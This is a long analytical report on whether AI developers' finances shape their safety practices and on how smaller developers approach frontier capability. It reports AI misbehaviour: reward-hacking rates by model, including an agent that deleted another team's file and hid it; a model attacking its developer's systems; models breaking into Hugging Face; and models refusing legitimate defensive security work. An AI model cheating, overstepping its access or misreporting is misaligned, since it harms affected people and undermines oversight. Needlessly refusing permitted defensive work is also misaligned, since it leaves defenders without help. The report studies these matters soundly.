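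Midjourney disclosed almost nothing, even though it had neither impatient investors nor an obvious shortage of cash. It has financed itself from customers' subscriptions and says it is profitable. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which fits the idea that customers influence a developer more than its finances do. However, a company can score well on this index by describing its training data in detail, which takes effort but doesn't make a model less dangerous.

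### Tests of the models themselves

Outsiders can test companies' models themselves instead of relying on what the companies publish. The security startup Gray Swan did this for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched on December 1, 2026, with results from 17 tests. One of the tests measures reward hacking, or getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task.

As described by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. These are some of the results for 20 models:

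| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Very rich companies made every model in this table, including the best and the worst of the 20. Google's three models alone range from 8 to almost 63 per cent. One possible reason is that Google puts less work into training its Flash models, which are its cheaper, faster line. Even a rich company can economise on a particular product.

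Open-weight models did badly as a group. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI were among the worst cheaters. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, summed up the results as showing that open models fare worst, but the two highest cheating rates belong to closed models. Nvidia is one of the world's most valuable companies, yet its models did badly alongside those of two much smaller Chinese developers. This suggests that open publication, or something that goes with it, matters more than a developer's budget.

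Gray Swan's public contests show a similar pattern. In the one that ran from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people tried to get 24 models to break their rules. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, with 11.4 per cent of attempts succeeding, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the most resistant, at 0.3 per cent. Wealthy companies also made all four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Testers broke two of them but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

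Cheating matters for safety because, as InternetUA notes, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But how much a model cheats is an imperfect measure of how hard its developer tried to prevent it. One developer might work on the problem for months without solving it, and another might avoid it through luck or because its engineers are better at designing training.

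### Other explanations for poor results

#### Age

The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, and the other six are older. If age had no bearing on the scores, the chance of the three youngest companies taking the bottom three places would be 1 in 84. Age therefore fits the index even better than money does, and it accounts for xAI's failing grade, which a lack of money can't explain. New companies need time to hire specialists and write policies.

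Someone could notice this pattern only after seeing the scores, though, and anyone who checks enough characteristics of nine companies will find one that fits. Age also doesn't explain why Anthropic came first, since it is only two years older than the three that failed.

#### What the leaders believe

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, when it was less than three years old and had raised about $1.5 billion. Mistral was at least three years old when the institute stopped collecting evidence and had raised nearly twice as much, but it had no framework. The founders' beliefs are a plausible reason for the difference. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, whereas reviewers for the index found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down extreme risks.

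Richer and poorer Chinese developers also talk about danger in similar ways. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that the chief AI scientist of Tencent, a far larger company, called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The writer has the impression that Chinese developers increasingly expect AI to match people but give less thought to AI that far surpasses them. If so, they may do little to prevent a loss of control over AI, however much money they have, because they don't expect it to happen.

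Some AI researchers continue their work despite misgivings. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would advance anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also thinks everyone should have open, cheap access to the most advanced AI, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu was writing for himself, not DeepSeek, but his reasons for working fast and publishing openly have nothing to do with the company's finances.

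Leaders' stated beliefs can also follow their interests, as Stockton Rush's may have done at OceanGate. An outsider who found that leaders' convictions predict safety work would still need to find out whether their interests had shaped those convictions.

#### National rules

Reviewers thought Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices. China's rules have focused on what chatbots say and on reporting to the state, so a company that follows them closely may produce few of the public documents that American reviewers look for.

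Mistral came last in the index even though it is subject to the EU's AI Act, which imposes more requirements on developers than any American law. But its duties under the Act had applied for less than a year when the institute stopped collecting evidence, and the European Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. A later edition of the index will be a better test of whether the law changes Mistral's behaviour.

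#### Open publication

Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba all publish their models' weights. Outsiders such as Artificial Analysis often test those weights without filters, which makes the developers look worse in some comparisons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them on safety.

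Comparing only companies that publish their model weights could hide part of the effect of money on safeguards. A developer with few customers and a small marketing budget may publish its weights to get attention. If so, its lack of money has weakened its safeguards by leading it to publish, and a comparison with other open developers would not show that.

#### Distance from the frontier

Developers with weaker models have less reason to run expensive tests, but the institute grades all companies against the same standard. Some of the lower scores could therefore reflect a sensible judgement that a model isn't dangerous enough to need more testing.

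A much less capable model could reasonably have weaker safeguards, but a lag of a few months can't excuse safeguards that are far behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on cyber tasks as Anthropic's best models had four to seven months earlier. Anthropic had been adding special safeguards against help with biological weapons since May 2025, starting with a model that was probably weaker than GLM-5.2.

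Developers seem to become more careful as their models get more capable. MiniMax, whose M3.1 Flash complied with 44 per cent of harmful requests in Arena's test, held back some abilities from the public version of its next flagship model, M4, in December 2026. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports the company's statement that M4 had broken modern encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's own systems during testing. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and relies on the company's account. MiniMax had also raised money by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, so both its wealth and its model's abilities had grown by the time it became more cautious.

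### OpenAI is short of cash too

Most of these comparisons treat large companies as rich, but OpenAI's struggle to complete a $20 billion funding round shows that a large company can be short of cash. *OpenAI连安全投入都要砍，AI失控的风险会不会更高？* (数码风物志, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by November 6. It also cites a forecast from The Information that the company would use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, and says OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. These numbers are less certain than they look because the article is an AI-generated digest of other outlets' reporting.

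If they are right, OpenAI was spending $3.75 billion a month more than it took in, and the missing $9 billion would have covered about ten weeks of that shortfall. OpenAI doesn't publish its cash balance, so outsiders can't calculate its runway. It can probably raise money in ways a startup can't, for example by borrowing or by asking its suppliers to invest.

数码风物志 mentions talk that OpenAI would cut its safety spending, but found no official figures to support it. If anything, the public evidence suggests the opposite. In September OpenAI paused training of its strongest model after a safety incident, an expensive step while raising money. In November, with the funding round still open, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. But work on that model began months earlier, and any cuts made in late 2026 might not show until its 2027 models.

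OpenAI's low cheating rate is evidence that money improves safety if OpenAI counts as a rich company, but evidence that a shortage of cash does little harm if it counts as one that is running short. Researchers would need to know how long each developer's cash will last to settle this, and none of the comparisons record that.

### Following one company over time

A better test would compare the same company before and after it raised money, since its founders, country and approach to publishing would mostly stay the same. A few rough examples exist, but their results conflict.

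xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, and its grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from D in the previous edition to F. Z.ai listed its shares the same month and fell from D to D-. Both results contradict the idea that new money leads to better safety work, but other things changed as well. xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, and the institute added indicators on military use and on serious incidents, just after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

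DeepSeek fits the claim better. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported in October that the company was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's support, and DeepSeek published its policy on the most serious risks in December. However, it had already hired Concordia AI to assess the August version of its model. Its models were also becoming more capable, and other Chinese developers were tightening their releases at about the same time.

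Anthropic's safety commitment was stronger when the company was poorer. In 2023 it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It weakened that promise in 2026, when it had many times more money and more to lose by stopping.

#### How many companies a study would need

Comparing a few companies at one moment can detect only a very large effect. Studies of other industries found that a typical difference in finances changed accident or injury rates by 5 to 20 per cent. Suppose that being short of cash cuts an AI developer's testing time by 10 per cent, and that testing time ordinarily varies between companies by about half of its average. A common rule of thumb gives the number of companies needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect:

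16 × (50 ÷ 10)² = 400

The world doesn't have 400 rich and 400 poor developers of capable AI models. A study that followed each company over time would need far fewer, because permanent differences between companies would not affect the comparison. If the change in a company's testing time from one model to the next varied by only 15 per cent, each group would need 16 × (15 ÷ 10)² = 36 companies. That is still a large share of the industry, but the study could reach that number by counting several funding rounds from each company.

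Such a study would also need a comparison group. Developers that raise money might go from three weeks of testing to six, while similar ones that raise none go from three to five because everyone's models have become more dangerous. The new money would then account for only one of the three extra weeks. Even this comparison could overstate the money's effect if investors prefer well-run companies that would have tested more anyway.

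Researchers could reduce that problem by studying changes in funding unrelated to how a company is run, as Cohn and Wardlaw did with oil prices and the 2007 credit freeze. US rules that took effect in January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese AI developers. Startups that had relied on American funds lost a source of money for political reasons, while those with Chinese backers were less affected. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the rules, although there may be too few companies for a firm answer.

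Data on testing times and cash balances are mostly confidential, but old open-weight models are still available to download. Researchers could run the same safety tests on every version a developer has released, then check whether the results change after each funding round. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* shows that such tracking is possible. Over about a year, estimated risks from DeepSeek's and MiniMax's models rose and then fell, while estimated risks increased in biology for models from Tencent and in loss of control for models from xAI, both much richer companies. Nobody seems to have matched results like these to the dates when the companies raised money.

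## Whether smaller developers can reach frontier capability

A carelessly tested model can contribute to a catastrophe only if it is capable enough to do serious damage. Almost no smaller developer can afford to build the world's most capable model, but matching the previous year's best model costs much less, and a model at that level may be capable enough to cause some kinds of serious damage.

### What a frontier model costs

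Published cost estimates usually cover the final training run, which produces the released model. The most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI.

A developer spends most of its research computing on other things. It tries out ideas on small models, generates training data, and trains some models that fail or that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on final runs:

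| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | $480m |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216m | 12.3% | $27m |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | $32m |

These shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to assume what the companies paid for chips and how efficiently they used them. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's total comes from a single video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent.

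If leading developers spend most of their money finding out what works, a company that already knows what works could copy the result at a fraction of the cost. That company would probably spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs than a leader does. MiniMax may fit this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

Staff and other costs come on top. Epoch AI divided up the spending of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the other two:

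| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $4.1bn | $142m | $183m |
| Computing for customers | $2.7bn | $38m | $9m |
| Staff | $2.9bn, including other costs | $48m | $72m |
| Other costs | Included above | $86m | $48m |
| Total | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |
| Revenue | $4.5bn | $53m | $27m |

The leading developers' spending has since grown sharply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, a year of MiniMax's spending on research computing would cover little more than one day of Anthropic's costs. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, Epoch AI found.

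#### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known evidence that a frontier model can be cheap is DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for the cost of training V3. In its December 2024 technical report, the company calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The figure is believable for what it covers, but the same report says it leaves out earlier research and experiments, and it doesn't include salaries. If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at the other three companies, the full computing bill would have been between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek also owned its chips instead of renting them. SemiAnalysis put the cost of its servers at well over $1 billion, although DeepSeek used them for more than one model.

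News reports often gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. R1 started from V3, and DeepSeek later said the additional training cost $294,000. That figure excludes what the company had already spent on earlier steps, including training V3.

#### What smaller developers can afford

Mistral is among the best-funded of the smaller developers outside the United States and China. After two funding rounds in 2023, it raised €600 million in 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, supplied €1.3 billion of the 2025 round. The four rounds total about €2.8 billion, which would cover Anthropic's computing costs for roughly a month.

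According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October 2026. It had also promised to buy about $800 billion of computing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. By comparison, Arcee's September round was at least $150 million.

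Revenue doesn't close the gap between smaller developers and the frontier. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Anthropic itself took in $17 billion in the third quarter and still made an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Mistral or Discovery Loop could have paid the $480 million that OpenAI's final training runs cost in 2024, but not the other $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing. A smaller developer that wants a strong model therefore has to get most of what that research taught OpenAI from somebody else.

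### Where smaller developers stood in late 2026

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI have spent enormous sums but aren't in that group, so money alone is evidently not enough to reach the frontier.

Mistral's latest attempt to catch up is Large 4, which it offered as a preview on October 6, 2026, before publishing the weights on October 29. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), the company's vice-president of science says the 10-megawatt computing cluster was "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

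Mistral published these scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write and run software. The score for Anthropic's model comes from Nolan:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 60.9% |
| Large 4 | Mistral | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 40% |
| V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 31% |
| Large 4 (preview) | Mistral | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 21% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 6% |

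Large 4 had caught up with the best Chinese open-weight model on this test but was still about 20 points behind Anthropic's model. In a blind comparison of programming answers, graders preferred Large 4 to all three Chinese models they tried, but chose Claude Opus 5.5 over it 78 per cent of the time. Mistral's vice-president called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but the company's own chart of a broader cybersecurity index shows it at 51 per cent, behind models from DeepSeek (57) and Xiaomi (56).

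Mistral's Large 4 preview did less well on general tests. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Artificial Analysis gave it 38 points, below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis changed its index so that 60 per cent of the tests had private questions or secret answers. The preview's score fell to 25, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article. Twelve models with open weights, or weights their makers had promised to open, lost 12 to 16 points.

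One likely reason is that some developers had trained on material resembling the public tests. The new tests may also be harder in ways that lower weaker models' scores more. Either way, public benchmarks probably make smaller developers look closer to the frontier than they are.

Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench from 28 to 41 per cent. Such a quick gain is encouraging for a company with little money, but it complicates safety testing, because outsiders who tested the preview in early October had tested a noticeably weaker model than the one people could download at the end of the month. Mistral says the final version refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, slightly more than the preview did. Those requests come from standard public tests, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model resists a determined attacker.

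#### Chinese developers may fall further behind

Britain's AI Security Institute had put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind Anthropic's best models on cyber tasks. By late November, Chinese models looked likely to fall up to nine months behind, according to an estimate in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

Specific delays support the direction of the forecast. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source said the launch could slip into early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion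 parameters. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

A lag measured in months also doesn't show where a follower's ability comes from. In a LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separated what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and the outputs of American models. Part of a follower's progress would stop if the leaders stopped or found a way to keep their advances to themselves, and this applies to a cash-strapped startup in California as well as to a Chinese developer.

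### Cheaper ways to a capable model

#### Building on open weights

A company that downloads an open-weight model benefits from another developer's pretraining, experiments and failed runs. Skywork, a Singaporean company that began in online karaoke, used to pretrain its own language models. Interconnects found that by 2025 it was adapting other companies' models instead. One of its models started from InternVL3, which itself used Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

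Further training can add real ability, as three weeks of it did for Large 4. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements across the industry increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Some of the cheapest gains require no training. In an experiment Benaich describes, better tools, context and feedback raised the success rate of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on 100 programming tasks from 52.5 to 65.5 per cent without changing its weights.

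This route is limited by what others publish. If the best open-weight model is nine months behind the leaders, a company that adapts it starts nine months behind, though it may do better on a narrow task. DeepSeek and MiniMax have become more cautious about releases, which could leave future startups with a weaker starting point. Running these models is also expensive. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 takes up more than a terabyte, so a company needs at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it.

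#### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a large number of requests and trains its own model on the answers. This saves much of the cost of writing good examples or finding them by trial and error.

The textbook can be very cheap. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, at an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, the whole collection would have cost:

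13 million × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1 million = $390,000

That is about 0.3 per cent of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year, before the cost of training on the answers.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere, but the leading American companies forbid customers to use their models' output to train competing ones. Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) reported that Anthropic says unauthorised distillation is helping Chinese rivals close the gap. Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls at the time and would benefit if its competitors slowed down, so its account of how much distillation matters needs some outside support.

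One of The Business Times' sources said that GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because of increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A company can block accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests, or hide its model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than a bare answer. Developers trying to copy the model can respond by spreading their requests over more accounts. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

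Even without safeguards against distillation, a developer that relies on it has to wait until the stronger model is available, and can't copy one that a leading laboratory keeps for internal use. It can go beyond the model it copied by adding its own reinforcement learning, but then it has to pay for original research.

#### Falling prices

Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the cost of getting a given level of performance from AI has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023 (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). At that rate, which is about thirteenfold a year, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $79 in a year and $6 in two.

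This is the price of using AI, which matters to a startup that serves customers and to anyone who wants to run a dangerous model. The price of training one has fallen more slowly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a final run that costs $500 million today would cost $20 million, the price of Arcee's whole 2025 line-up, after a little over three years:

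500 ÷ 20 = 25, or about 4.6 halvings, and 4.6 × 8 months ≈ 37 months

Cheaper chips, distillation or a good open-weight model would each shorten the time a smaller developer needs to reach frontier capability. Because of the last two, the nine-month estimate for Chinese developers and the three-year calculation for a company training on its own can both be reasonable.

#### Rented chips

A startup doesn't need to buy chips. In late November 2026, access to one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times. Renting 3,800 of them, as many as Mistral used for Large 4, for three months would cost:

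3,800 × 24 hours × 90 days × $7.19 ≈ $59 million

Mistral or Discovery Loop could easily pay that amount. Arcee could have paid it only after its September round, and doing so would have used a large part of the new money. A failed run would cost as much as a successful one.

American export controls stop Chinese developers from importing the best chips, so many rented chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing overseas. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from both the American government and American AI companies. Some chips will still reach China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth there through Malaysia.

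The rule doesn't apply to a poor startup in Paris or San Francisco, and might even help it by lowering chip prices. Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and the B300's price fell 7 per cent between the end of October and November 24. Other things also affect chip prices, so the rule may not have caused the fall.

#### AI that does AI research

AI can also do some of the research that smaller developers can't afford. Benaich describes autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits training code, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the change if it helps. One chip can run about 96 of these experiments in an eight-hour night, which costs about $58 at the B300's price.

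The leading laboratories use the same method with better models and far more chips. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, while people set the tasks and supervised. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share-sale documents to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI.

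Using AI to do research could narrow or widen the gap between small and large developers, depending on whether research is limited more by skilled people or by computing power. If skilled people are scarce, a small company could gain a great deal by using AI instead. But MiniMax spent only 15 per cent of its money on staff, and Z.ai 23 per cent, so replacing every employee would save less than a quarter of either company's costs. Both spent far more on computing, which AI systems doing research also use. These systems could still help by finding methods that need less computing, but a small experiment doesn't always predict what happens in a model a thousand times larger.

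The best research models may also never reach the companies that need them most, because a laboratory that believes its lead depends on an internal model has a strong reason not to sell it.

### Do small budgets catch up?

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that smaller developers will eventually reach frontier capability. Each further increase in computing power improves a model's predictions by less than the one before. A leader that already uses a lot of computing power therefore gains little from spending more, while a company that uses much less gains a lot from each improvement in efficiency.

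Suppose each tenfold increase in effective computing power cuts a model's avoidable error by a fifth. ("Effective" means after allowing for better chips and methods.) A leader always has 1,000 times as much as a small developer:

| Efficiency gain so far | Small developer's error | Leader's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

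The gap halves at each stage, even though the leader remains just as much richer. If the leader's budget also grew tenfold at each stage, the gap would still shrink, from 0.49 to 0.30 and then 0.18.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that large investors tend to reach new capabilities before smaller companies do, even as training becomes more efficient. Greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of capability (the access effect), but it also lets every developer do more with the money it has (the performance effect). A leading developer that can train a model for a tenth of the previous price will probably spend as much as before and get a better model.

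Much of this disagreement is about how to measure the gap between developers. Gundlach and his co-authors use errors in predicting text, and argue that these track useful abilities. But a small reduction in error may let an agent finish a week's work instead of getting stuck on the second day. On a test with a maximum score, all developers eventually score near the top and the gap disappears, though the leader may be getting further ahead on work the test doesn't include.

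The convergence could also take too long to matter. If better training methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every eight months, a thousandfold reduction takes more than six and a half years. Gundlach and other colleagues later found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many past gains were much larger for big models than for small ones. If that continues, developers with small budgets will benefit less from each new method than the average suggests.

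The leaders' budgets have also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and that the world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A company with a fixed budget was falling behind both OpenAI and the industry as a whole.

The access effect matters most for the danger from smaller developers. A poor company can pose that danger without ever catching up with the leader, because it only has to reach the level at which a badly protected model can do great harm. Both papers predict that the cost of reaching any fixed level will fall.

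### How much a nine-month lag means

A model can be far behind the frontier and still be more dangerous than any model that existed a year earlier, because the danger depends on what it can do rather than how it compares with the best current models.

METR's time horizons give a rough way to convert one measure into the other. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR reported that horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. For a follower nine months behind:

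9 ÷ 3.6 = 2.5 doublings

27 hours ÷ 2^2.5 ≈ 4.8 hours

The same calculation for other lags gives:

| Months behind | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 | 7.0 hours |
| 9 | 4.8 hours |
| 12 | 2.7 hours |

If the pace holds, a follower with a horizon of 4.8 hours while the leader is at 27 will reach 27 hours nine months later, when the leader is at about 153. If a 27-hour horizon is enough for some kind of attack, the lag only delays the follower's ability to support it by nine months.

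The two measures may not be this easy to reconcile, because the nine-month estimate describes Chinese models in general, whereas METR tests particular kinds of task. A model trained on a leading model's answers to programming questions might be four months behind on those questions and a year behind on work it was given no examples of. The drop in open models' scores on private tests suggests that such unevenness is common.

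The calculation also assumes that the follower improves as fast as the leader. If chip controls stretched the follower's doubling time to five months, it would take 12.5 months, not nine, to go from 4.8 hours to 27. A time horizon also doesn't measure danger directly. Helping a novice grow a virus depends on specialised knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which may improve faster or slower than software skills. A 50 per cent success rate might be useless for an attack that allows only one attempt but enough for one that the attacker can repeat.

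Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that any ability that appears at the frontier would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. It based this on open models that run on a personal computer, so people with far less money than a startup can reach a given level of capability soon after the frontier does.

#### Time for defenders

When a leading model becomes able to find serious flaws in software, its developer can use the lag before freely downloadable models catch up to give defenders access, so that they can fix those flaws first. Nine months is long enough to repair a widely used program, though many organisations take longer to install the repair. Defenders will also have a much stronger model than attackers, provided that attackers can't gain access to the leading one.

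Defenders who have access to the leading model can't always use it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Nolan reported that the models refused much of the work because it resembled an attack, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai, which was less capable but more useful in this case.

Biological defences take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. A nine-month lag would give governments time to improve screening of DNA orders and stockpile masks, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine against a threat nobody has identified yet.

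### How a struggling developer stops being poor or independent

Smaller developers that come close to the frontier often don't stay poor. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in January 2026, and DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion by October. Investors pay for capability, so a company with a dangerously capable model will usually raise money more easily than one with a weaker model. The most worrying case, a company with a highly capable model and almost no money, may therefore be uncommon or short-lived. It becomes more likely if investors lose interest in the whole industry at once, because capability would then no longer attract funding.

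Some startups are well funded from the start. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first round in 2025, before it had released a product, and Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop each began with at least $1 billion. All three had founders who had held senior jobs at leading laboratories. Perhaps a few dozen people could raise money this way, and even $2 billion doesn't last long at the frontier, since Anthropic would spend that much on computing in under three weeks.

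Other companies sell themselves, as MosaicML did in 2023, when the data company Databricks bought it for about $1.3 billion. MosaicML trained open models and helped customers train their own. A buyer that absorbs a startup outright usually takes on its liabilities, so people harmed by the startup's models can sue a richer company. The buyer may also have lawyers and security staff that the startup lacked. But it can give a careless team much more computing power, and the merger doesn't require it to improve the team's testing.

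Larger companies often hire the people they want from a startup without buying the rest of the business, as Google did with Character.AI. Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. In early March 2024, it announced a model that it said nearly matched GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it for a licence to Inflection's models.

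Adept was building AI agents for office work until June 2024, when Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have required devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its own models.

Inflection efficiently trained a model close to the best in the world, but its business could not pay for the next one. Most of the people who understood its model and users left for a company with plenty of money, where they were presumably under less pressure to hurry for lack of cash. Inflection kept the model and the users. If a similar company has a dangerous model when most of its staff leave, the few who remain will have to monitor the model's use, protect its weights and respond to incidents.
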